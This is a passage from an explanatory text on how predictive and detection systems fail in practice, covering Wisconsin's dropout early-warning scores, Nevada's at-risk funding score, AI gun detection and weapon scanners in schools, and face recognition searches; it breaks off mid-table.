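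### Testing the effect at the threshold

The predictions could be accurate without changing any student's course. Comparing students who were labeled high-risk with those who weren't can't show whether the predictions had an effect, because the labeled students were already in more trouble. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above and just below the fixed threshold for the label.

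A student whose score plus margin comes to 78.4 gets the high-risk label, while one at 78.6 gets the moderate label. The two are otherwise nearly alike, and chance largely determines which side of the threshold each falls on. If the label leads to effective help, the graduation rate should be higher just below the threshold than just above it.

The researchers first kept only students within one point of the threshold, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They then fitted a straight line to the graduation outcomes on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. In practice, they did this in one step, by choosing the values of α, τ, γ and β that make this sum as small as possible:

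$$\sum_{|u_i-t|\le h}\big(Y_i-\alpha-\tau D_i-\gamma(u_i-t)-\beta D_i(u_i-t)\big)^2$$

Here Y is 1 if student *i* graduated on time and 0 otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 1, u is the score plus the margin, t is the threshold and h is the one-point limit. D is 1 for students with the high-risk label and 0 for the others. The terms with γ and β give each side of the threshold its own slope, so that a general trend doesn't show up as an effect of the label. The estimated effect is τ, the jump at the threshold.

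| Change of label | Students | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, so the label may have had no effect. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had had no effect on these students, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. When Perdomo and colleagues presented the study at a conference in June 2025, they still wrote in their summary that DEWS might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent and that they couldn't reliably rule out that it had no benefit.

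The method also compares the effects of the two labels only for students near the threshold, so it gives no information about students at much higher risk. The department let schools set their own thresholds, and a counsellor could use the score instead of the label. A school that did either might have helped its students a great deal without producing any jump at 78.5.

### From a label to a student who gets help

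The DEWS model only predicted which students might drop out. The department's case for the system also depended on somebody opening the list, noticing a student, finding out what was wrong and providing something that worked.

Use of the system was fairly high, with around two thirds of Wisconsin districts logging on each year, but what happened after that is mostly undocumented. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically collect data on the help that students received. The state's education department did run training and publish an action guide, but one superintendent told The Markup that it had "just handed us the data". Middle schools in Racine once used the scores to choose students for a programme that sent disruptive pupils to a separate classroom,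 and it is unclear whether this counts as help.

So nobody can tell whether flagged students got no help, got help that didn't work, or got help whose effect was too small for the study to detect. Randomised trials of other early-warning systems suggest the difficulty isn't unique to Wisconsin. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states introduced such a system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

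The whole system failed unexpectedly, more than the model did. An AUROC of 0.80 made it reasonable to expect DEWS to rank students, but it was no evidence that schools had the staff, money or knowledge to help those at the top of the list.

Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, about six months after The Markup's report. In its letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it explored tools to meet the current needs of staff and students. The letter didn't mention accuracy or race. In August 2026, the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the system's future.

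### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything available about a student and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, spending and average test results. They then used each model to select, from a test set of about 40,000 students, the 11% with the lowest predicted chance of graduating.

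Of the students the full model selected, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model selected. The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. An intervention that adds five percentage points to a student's chance of graduating can do so for anyone whose chance is well below 95%, so both groups would gain equally. The students the school-level model selected also had better attendance and test scores, and might respond to help more easily.

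That conclusion depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. Suppose instead that help enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate to do so. Among 1,000 students chosen by the full model, 390 would otherwise fail, so help would enable about 49 of them to graduate, compared with 40 among 1,000 chosen by the school-level model. Individual scores would then have some value, though perhaps less than their cost. School-level selection also misses struggling students in successful districts, as Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge.

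The researchers' stronger argument is that dropouts are concentrated in a few schools, which can be identified without machine learning. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Helping a whole school can also include smaller classes or better buildings, which help aimed at individual students cannot. The researchers warn against applying these results to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

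### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Schools are supposed to respond to a high-risk prediction by helping the student graduate, and if the help works, the prediction turns out false. Perdomo and colleagues call this a "self-negating prophecy", and it makes accuracy hard to measure once schools start acting on the scores.

Suppose 100 students have similar records and 60 of them would graduate on time without help. The model correctly gives each a score of 60, and they all get the high-risk label. Their school helps them, and 80 graduate on time. Anyone who checks the predictions afterwards will count 80 false alarms instead of 60, so the model will look less accurate because the school's help worked.

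Retraining can then undo the success. A model trained on these 100 students will give similar students a score of 80, because the data include the graduation outcomes but don't show that the school helped. With a three-point margin, those students get only a moderate label. If the school stops helping them as a result, the graduation rate will fall back to 60 in 100.

DEWS was vulnerable to this problem. The department retrained its models every year on the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew. It trained the 2020–21 eighth-grade model on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and schools had received scores for some of them. If a label instead discourages a student who then drops out, the prediction looks accurate.

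However, successful help can't explain most of the gap between DEWS's scores and actual graduation rates. White students with scores around 35 graduated about 80% of the time, a gap of 45 points, while the label raised graduation rates by at most 12 points among students near the threshold.

A state could measure a model's accuracy cleanly by running it without showing anyone the scores, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model. To measure usefulness, it could show the scores to a random selection of schools and compare their graduation rates with those of the other schools. For eighth graders, either test would take more than four years, and the first would mean not using the scores to help struggling children.

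### Nevada changes what "at risk" means

Nevada pays school districts extra for students it considers at risk. In 2022, the first year of its current funding formula, it identified them by eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, a proxy for poverty. This measure was imprecise because, as the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now explains in *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada’s Most Vulnerable Students*, some schools with many eligible students classified all their students as eligible.

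A 2023 law redefined the group as the fifth of students most in need of extra help to graduate. To identify them, the state used the "GRAD score" from Infinite Campus, the company that runs its student records system. The score uses about 70 data points on academic work, attendance, behaviour and home life. It determined payments from 1 July 2023. The state excludes students who already attract funding as English learners or through special education.

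Figures from the Nevada Department of Education show the size of the change:

| | Lunch measure | GRAD score, 2023–24 | GRAD score, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students funded as at risk | 271,618 | 63,049 | 60,727 |
| Total funding | $66.9 million | $197.8 million | $200.1 million |
| Funding per student | $246 | $3,138 | $3,294 |
| Washoe County's share | $4.3 million | $15.4 million | $10.4 million |

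The law fixes the size of the group at a fifth of all students, so even a perfect model would have produced much the same count. The 77% fall is therefore not evidence that the model overlooked 200,000 children. The count would still be a fifth if every student in Nevada became twice as likely to drop out. Educate Nevada Now objects to this cap in *Finally, A Review of At-Risk*, and says schools report that students with very low achievement are being left out. It also notes that the new formula serves about as many students as the state's older targeted programmes did.

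This distribution shift was a concept shift caused by a change in the law. A poor child with good grades was classified as at risk in 2022 but not in 2023, although nothing about the child had changed.

Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, written for Nevada's funding commission, that 96% of students with at-risk scores were also eligible for free or reduced-price lunch. Students with at-risk scores were far more likely than others to score at the lowest level in English (60% compared with 26%). These figures make the score plausible, but they don't test whether it identifies students who won't graduate, which Tanner and colleagues assume. The company keeps its formula secret, and in January 2025 the Great Basin Sun reported a legislator's objections to that in *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*.

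### A changeable score in a yearly budget

The budget problem arose even though total funding nearly tripled, because the state had concentrated the money on far fewer students and the group kept changing. Tanner and colleagues found that 47% of the students who qualified in 2022–23 no longer did a year later, and that almost as many new students replaced them. Just over half of the departures came from changes in students' scores, and most of the others from students leaving the public school system. If Nevada had used direct certification, which identifies poor families through their benefit records, 28% would have left the group.

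These changes nearly cancelled out across the state but not in every district. The number of at-risk students in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, fell by 49 out of 53,670. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, it fell by 36%, and the county's at-risk funding dropped by a third the next year. Under direct certification, Washoe's number would have fallen by 7%. Funding changes like this make it hard for a district to hire a counsellor, because the money may disappear after a year.

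Such changes are desirable in an early-warning system, because a score should respond when a student starts missing school, but Nevada used the scores for a purpose that needs stability. Infinite Campus told Education Week (2024) that it wasn't qualified to advise on school finance or recommend where a state should set the cutoff, but Nevada adopted the company's own percentile cutoff.

Basing funding on the scores also creates a version of Wisconsin's feedback problem. If a school spends the money well, its students' attendance and grades improve, their scores rise, and the school loses the money. The formula can't distinguish a student who no longer needs help from one who is doing well because of it. There is no evidence that this caused the drop in Washoe.

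Funding whole schools might be steadier. Tanner and colleagues found that the extra support Nevada gives its lowest-rated schools had generally improved test results, particularly in Clark County. At-risk students improved somewhat less than their classmates. But only 39% of at-risk students attend those schools, so this approach would miss most of the students the law is meant to help.

In 2025, a subcommittee of Nevada's state board of education began looking for a replacement for the GRAD score. The minutes of its August meeting, *“At-Risk” Subcommittee Meeting* (Nevada State Board of Education, 2025), record members' concerns about the score's stability and transparency. The subcommittee considered combining benefit records with test results, which are easier to explain. However, students in some grades don't take the tests, and consultants warned that any method that selects only the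 extremes of a distribution will be volatile.

In October, a deputy attorney general advised the Nevada State Board of Education's subcommittee that the law requires a fifth of pupils but leaves the criteria open. The members asked for more data and hadn't yet agreed on a definition to recommend. By November 2026, state and district officials were proposing changes to the wider formula to steady the funding of districts with falling enrolment, as reported by Hernandez (2026), in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*

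## Weapon detection in schools

A school has minutes at most to check a gun alert, whereas Wisconsin's schools had years to check a dropout prediction. The police who respond to a gun alert are also armed. Two technologies produce these alerts. Software from Omnilert and ZeroEyes searches images from ordinary security cameras for guns in plain view, while walk-through scanners from Evolv check pockets and bags for metal weapons.

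Schools buy both mainly to prevent shootings. Shootings are so rare in any one school that the buyer will probably never see the system prevent one, and day to day, staff mostly see false alarms. Even so, the market is large. Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*.

### Searching camera frames for guns

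The camera software detects objects with a neural network, which draws boxes around objects in a video frame and gives each box a label, such as "person" or "gun", and a confidence score. If a "gun" box scores above a threshold, the software sends the frame to a person to check. ZeroEyes trained its model on images of more than 100 types of firearm, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

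A gun takes up very little of a wide camera view. If the camera has N pixels across and a viewing angle of θ, an object of length L at distance d, seen from the side, covers about

$$n \approx \frac{N\,L}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels. Take a 20 cm pistol and a camera with 1,920 pixels across and a 90-degree view. The pistol covers about 38 pixels at 5 metres, 19 at 10 metres and fewer than 10 at 20 metres. Blur, glare and the hand around the grip hide some of those. With so little detail in the object itself, a model has every reason to use its surroundings too, including how the person is standing.

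Baltimore County, Maryland, bought Omnilert's software in 2023 for its roughly 176 schools and programmes. Omnilert said at the time that the product would identify and verify a gun threat in seconds and could lock doors and notify the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the slower process the district planned, in which trained staff in its safety department review each alert, validate or cancel it, and call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators also get the alerts, but only for their information.

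### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting for a ride home with three friends after football practice at Kenwood High School. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. In the table below, the first row and the dispatch time come from a later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The other times come from the district.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
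| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an image of Allen, and Omnilert's own reviewers approve it |
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes out to school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
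| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

Two separate errors led to this. The software and Omnilert's reviewers mistook a harmless object for a gun, and then somebody acted on an alert that the district had cancelled 11 minutes earlier. The first error alone would have done almost no harm, because the alert would have ended at 7:06, as thousands of others in the county had.

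### Two explanations of the image error

Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colouring on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. He told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*) that the image still looked like a gun to most people, but that the company's privacy policy prevented it from releasing the picture. Police had shown Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. According to the lawsuit, the three officials recognised the bag within two minutes, which supports Allen's description.

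Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported its findings in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner quotes the office as concluding that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. The office also concluded that the software had not detected the bag as a threat.

Both accounts mention how Allen held the object, but they suggest different weaknesses. If the light and the bag caused the error, the training images didn't adequately cover conditions like those at Kenwood on an October evening, and Omnilert could collect more of them. If the position of his hand caused it, the model may have learned a shortcut, treating an object held at an angle near the hip as a pistol. More pictures of crisp bags wouldn't correct that, because people hold phones and keys the same way.

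Neither account seems to be based on an experiment, although one would be easy to run. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on two chest X-rays and measured how the predictions changed. Omnilert could similarly recolour the bag in the Kenwood frame, or erase it and leave the hand, and then run the model on the edited image.

The inspector general also looked into complaints that the software targeted students of colour, and found no bias. According to The Baltimore Banner, the reasoning was that the software responds to objects and doesn't consider race or gender. ZeroEyes told Undark something similar about its own product, which doesn't recognise faces. This argument doesn't rule out bias, because a model that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes on one group, for instance if dark skin and a dark object are harder to tell apart in poor light. To rule it out,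 somebody would have to compare false alerts between groups, allowing for how much time each group spends in front of the cameras.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still thinks race played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which cannot be determined by testing the software.

### The cancellation nobody passed on

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could miss the text announcing a cancellation. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the grounds.

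So the district had sent an alarming picture to someone who had no role in judging it and probably had little experience with such pictures. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. If those were spread evenly over 176 schools, each school would get one about every two weeks.

The alert also lost its uncertainty as it passed from person to person. The software had produced a possible match, which reviewers then rejected, but the first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News.

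The office recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. Investigators had heard that principals received in-person training before the system went live, but couldn't verify it because nobody produced attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

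### The lawsuit and the replies

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers. The claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. According to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, the students also want the court to stop the district using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

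Engel told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the district's position was that she hadn't known about it. Whether she knew may matter a great deal to the case against her, because she couldn't have overridden a decision she didn't know about. It matters less for the design of the system, which let a cancelled alert reach the police either way. The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen and didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

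The schools and the police declined to comment on the suit. Omnilert apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its tone was different in October 2025, when it said the system had operated as designed. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said then that the program "did what it was supposed to do", as quoted in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. In its newer statement, Omnilert explains that the software sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. The company credits the district's reviewers with cancelling the alert but doesn't mention that its own reviewers had approved it.

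### Fewer than 1% of alerts

The inspector general reported that fewer than 1% of Baltimore County's alerts had required staff to notify the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* turned this into a finding that 99% of alerts were false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports a similar interpretation in the lawsuit.

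That is probably a roughly accurate description of the alerts, but nobody measured it. The figure counts staff decisions, not whether a gun was present. An alert on a toy gun or a police officer's holstered pistol might be a reasonable detection that needs no call to the police. An alert that staff forwarded might have been false.

The inspector general's figure is the share of flags that mattered, which is closer to the positive predictive value and is bound to be low when real guns are so rare. A false-positive rate usually means the share of harmless inputs that the system flags, and the two can differ enormously. Suppose the software examines one frame a second from each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted, or about 821 million frames a day. If Engel's figure of 12 false alerts a day is right, the software wrongly flags about 1.5 frames in every 100 million, even though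 nearly all of its flags are wrong.

Both numbers are useful to a buyer. The tiny one explains why a district can afford to have people check every alert, while the large one shows what those people will find and gives them reason to doubt an alert's confidence score. According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert was rated 90%. If alerts with that rating were right nine times in ten, far more than 1% of all alerts should have led to a call to the police, unless most had much lower ratings or showed guns that posed no threat.

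The inspector general's figure also contains no information about guns the software missed.

### Antioch High School, January 2025

Omnilert's gun detection software missed a gun at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025. A 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding at least one other student before shooting himself. The system was running but raised no alert before the gunfire.

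Mitchell told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the student hadn't brandished the weapon in view of one running the gun detection software. The company has since advised schools to run the software on every eligible camera if they can, which suggests that some eligible cameras at Antioch weren't running it. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading.

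On either account, the model may have made no error on any frame it received. A test on stored pictures of guns would not have warned the school of this kind of failure, because every picture in such a test has a gun in view. The school needed to know how much of the building the software covered, and how long a gun would be visible in that area before somebody fired it.

On the second question, even a perfect detector has limits. Undark reports a claim that this kind of system can capture an image and dispatch officers in under five seconds. If the gun first came into view with the first shot, a shooter firing at Antioch's rate would have fired about three shots in that time, and the shooting would have ended long before any officer arrived. The software can do very little if a gunman keeps a pistol in his bag until he reaches the cafeteria, but it can help much more if he walks across a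 car park with a rifle in his hands.

In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, who survived the shooting, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. In his complaint, he contrasts what happened with marketing promises of "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". He also alleges that Omnilert failed to warn schools how much the system depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility, a claim that could succeed even if the software worked as designed.

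Omnilert reportedly removed the references to reliability from its website after the shooting and added a note about false alerts. Henin's lawyers call this an implicit admission. The changes may not be allowed as evidence, because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove fault.

### The clarinet and human review

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because ZeroEyes had reported a student with a gun, which was actually a clarinet. ZeroEyes employs analysts to confirm each detection before it alerts a school or the police, so an analyst had reviewed this one and confirmed it as a weapon.

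The principal afterwards asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. The analyst's mistake is easier to forgive if the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle. But children often play at school, and the human check is there to rule out objects that look like guns but aren't.

At Kenwood, too, the vendor's reviewers approved a false alert. Unlike the principal, they failed because they were judging the same image that had misled the software, a weakness of any review that starts from the same picture. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false alerts, and two reviewers would each wrongly approve 2% of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would be expected to approve 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.4, of the alerts. But both reviewers see the same blurred shape in the same light, so an image that fools one is more likely to fool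 the other. If that likelihood is 50%, ten false alerts would be expected to get through, 25 times as many.

The analysts' working conditions may make this worse. ZeroEyes told Undark that its monitoring screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy, but it also means that analysts have no earlier footage to check, which might show the same child taking a clarinet out of its case. They also have only seconds to decide, and they have good reason to approve doubtful images, because missing a gun could lead to deaths while a false alarm usually leads to a lockdown.

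More context helps reviewers judge an alert. Omnilert sent a short video with the still image, and the two district officials and the police sergeant who reviewed the Kenwood alert took up to two minutes and correctly rejected it. None of the three worked for Omnilert, which may have made them more willing to reject it. The reviewers caught the error, but the alert had already gone to people outside the review.

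### Evolv's scanners

Evolv's scanner doesn't need a line of sight to the weapon. Students walk between two pillars that produce a changing magnetic field. The field creates small currents in any metal, and those currents produce their own field, which sensors in the pillars record. The strength of this signal and how it changes depend on the metal's size, shape and type. An ordinary metal detector sounds an alarm whenever it detects enough metal, whereas Evolv's software classifies the signal as a likely weapon or a likely harmless object. In principle, students therefore needn't empty their pockets, and staff search only the people the software flags.

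Detection is difficult because some harmless objects give signals much like those of weapons. A laptop contains a lot of metal, and a knife may contain less than a steel water bottle.

In October 2022, a student at Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through the school's Evolv scanners and later stabbed a classmate, Ehni Ler Htoo. Utica replaced the scanners at the high school with traditional metal detectors. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that Htoo had sued Evolv, in a story about a decision by schools in Louisville, Kentucky, to spend $11.7 million on the company's scanners over two years.

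The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, cited the Utica case in a complaint against Evolv in November 2024. It alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its scanners could reliably detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. According to the complaint, staff raised the scanners' sensitivity after the stabbing to catch more knives, and the false alarm rate rose to about 50%.

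Evolv settled at once. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the inquiry was about its past marketing, not whether the technology worked. The settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true. But the stabbing is still a good example of an unexpected failure, because the school had bought the scanner expecting it to find weapons of this kind.

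### Sensitivity and bag checks

Every scanner of this type has a sensitivity setting, which is the threshold for an alert. An invented example shows the choice a school district faces in setting it. Suppose the scanner gives each person a score, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for people with harmless belongings, 1 for people with a knife and 3 for people with a gun. The district scans 14,000 people a day, nearly all of whom have only harmless belongings.

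| Threshold | Guns caught | Knives caught | Harmless people flagged | Bag checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low sensitivity) | 93% | 31% | 7% | 935 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 69% | 31% | 4,320 |
| 0 (high sensitivity) | 99.9% | 84% | 50% | 7,000 |

Most guns stand out at any of these settings, so a school that worries only about guns can keep the sensitivity low. Raising it finds more knives, but if somebody brings in one knife a week, moving from the first row to the second adds about 44,000 bag checks for each extra knife found.

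The figures for Baltimore City, a separate school system from Baltimore County, are close to those in the middle row. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, scanners in 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% trigger an alert. That makes 4,200 alerts a day, or roughly 156 per school. If the students at a school arrive over half an hour, staff get an alert about every 12 seconds. Nearly all are for items such as laptops and cans.

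The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year. At the same rate, a 180-day year would have produced about 756,000 alerts. When officials gave these figures to the city council, the scanners had found one BB gun so far that school year.

When the scanner flags a bag containing a weapon, staff will find the weapon only if they search the bag properly. After a few hundred false alarms from laptops, they are likely to search less carefully, for the same reason that nurses start to dismiss sepsis alerts. Raising the scanner's sensitivity may therefore reduce the share of weapons that the checkpoint catches, and the table doesn't account for this.

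Evolv scanners produced far fewer alerts per scan in a trial in New York's subway. The city's police used them at 20 stations for 30 days in 2024 and reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alerts, 12 knives and no guns. About one alert in 11 was for a knife. False alerts came to 4.3% of scans, a rate that would give Baltimore City around 600 a day instead of 4,200. The police may have used a lower sensitivity, and subway passengers may carry fewer laptops than students do, but the totals aren't detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

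The counts from the two cities also cannot show the scanners' sensitivity. Staff searched people who triggered an alert, so anyone who carried a knife through without triggering one would be counted as a harmless entry.

### Deterrence, guns found and layers

Allison Perkins-Cohen, chief of staff of Baltimore City's schools, told the council that the scanners seemed to be acting as a deterrent, since they weren't identifying many weapons. This is plausible, because a student who expects a search has a good reason to leave a knife at home. But the scanners would also identify few weapons if students had rarely brought them in the first place, or if the scanners were missing them. The city could test these explanations by comparing how many weapons turned up in other ways, such as in fights or locker searches, before and after it installed the scanners. If that number fell sharply, deterrence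 would be the best explanation.

Defenders have a stronger argument when they point out that the systems have found weapons. In January 2025, police arrested a student after an Evolv scanner led to the discovery of a loaded gun in his backpack. One such find may justify many searches of laptop bags. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but this total includes fake guns and doesn't show how many were at schools. Baltimore County officials gave Councilman Julian Jones examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but they described none of them in their public statement. Officials in Seminole County, Florida, where the clarinet incident took place, wouldn't say whether the $250,000 system had ever stopped a threat.

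The companies and districts also argue that detection is only one of several layers of security. Omnilert describes its product this way, and Baltimore County lists it alongside safety staff, secure entrances and a walk-through weapons detection system, Open Gate. The argument is good if the layers fail on different cases. A scanner at the door can find a pistol in a bag, which a camera can't, and a camera can spot a rifle outside the building before the person carrying it reaches the door. Critics such as the former school board member Fran Bush think traditional metal detectors, which Antioch didn't have, would probably have caught the gun.

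The argument is weaker if a district buys one layer of security in place of another. Money and staff time spent on 4,200 bag checks a day can't go to counselling or to following up a student with a history of threats. The Antioch gunman had such a history and had recently been suspended for threatening another student with a box cutter.

### Independent tests

There is little independent evidence on how well any of these products work. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual weapon detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. Undark also found little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented shootings in places like schools. Jacobs reports that there are few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes, and the company has published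 little about its accuracy or false alarms.

Evolv's scanner has had at least one outside test, by a sports-venue safety centre at the University of Southern Mississippi. According to the BBC, the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, a result omitted from the public version of the report. With so few walk-throughs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, and even the lower figure would have been useful for schools in Utica to know.

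Districts can run better tests even though shootings are rare. A district could have police officers carry unloaded guns and knives past its own cameras and through its own scanners on a day without students, in different bags and at different distances, and count the misses. It could then leave the settings alone for an ordinary month and count the false alerts. Keeping the same settings is important because a vendor that can lower the sensitivity between the two tests could pass both.

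## Face recognition and wrongful identification

Face recognition, unlike a gun detector, can lead police to somebody who was never at the scene, because the software compares a picture with a stored collection of faces and picks out whoever looks most like it. In the best-known American case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft after the software matched him to a picture of another man.

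The leading face recognition algorithms now make very few errors in tests. But the results that vendors advertise usually come from clear photographs of people who are in the collection being searched, while an investigator may have a blurred still of somebody who isn't in it.

### From a face to a score

*Face Recognition* (2026), by Patrick Grother of NIST, describes how face recognition software works. The software finds the face in a picture, aligns it to a standard position, and uses a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

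The system then compares two templates and gives a similarity score. One common method treats the lists as arrows, a and b, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If templates had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Real templates are much longer. The system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner chooses.

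Each face recognition algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, and the scores aren't probabilities. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 Idemia algorithm scored the pair 6,803.72, and a 2025 Paravision algorithm scored it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. A 2014 NEC algorithm failed to match the photographs, although its score of 0.562 was higher than Paravision's.

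An investigator would be wrong to read a score of 0.56 as a 56% chance that two pictures show the same man. That chance depends on the algorithm, how many other faces the system compared, and whether the man was in the collection.

### Checking one identity and searching millions

In verification, the system compares a face with one stored template, as when a phone checks that its owner is holding it. Apple estimates that a random person would have about a one in a million chance of unlocking somebody's phone this way. In a search, the system compares a picture, called the probe, with every template in a collection, called the gallery.

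A false match rate that is excellent for a phone can be useless for a search. If each comparison with a different person has a probability f of a false match, and the gallery holds N people other than the one in the probe, the expected number of false matches is Nf. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one follows from the same formula as an honest student's risk of a false flag, with N faces in place of n essays. For a false match rate of one in a million, the results are:

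| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The false match rate per comparison would have to be about one in a billion to reduce the chance of a false match to 1% in a gallery of ten million. Real comparisons aren't independent, because some people have many lookalikes and others have few, but the number of false matches still grows with the size of the gallery.

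The same arithmetic applies to live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested one such system on video from London and Cardiff streets in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). At a threshold that police have used in some deployments, the system recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. The laboratory measured false alerts with a list of 180,000 faces and scaled the result down to estimate the rate for shorter lists: one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with a list of 18,000, and one per 57,000 with a list of 1,800.

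About 35,000 people walked past the cameras on one day of filming in Oxford Street. At those rates, the longer list would produce about six false alerts in a day and the shorter one fewer than one. If ten people who were on both lists also walked past, either list would produce about nine correct alerts. If police made a list ten times longer by adding people who were unlikely to pass the camera, most of the extra alerts would therefore be false.

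### People who aren't in the gallery

Police investigating a past crime often use no threshold, so the system returns the most similar faces in order, however low their scores, and someone reviews them. If the person in the probe image isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, including the one ranked first.

A test that searches only for people in the gallery can't reveal this problem. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people in a gallery of about 180,000 images. Without a threshold, the right person was the top result in 3,510 of them (99.9%). It also ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the gallery, and those results depended entirely on the threshold.

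An invented caseload shows what the two kinds of search do together. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the person is in the gallery in 300 of them. The measured rates then give:

| Threshold | Searches that find the right person | Searches for absent people that return somebody | Share of searches with a result that include the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
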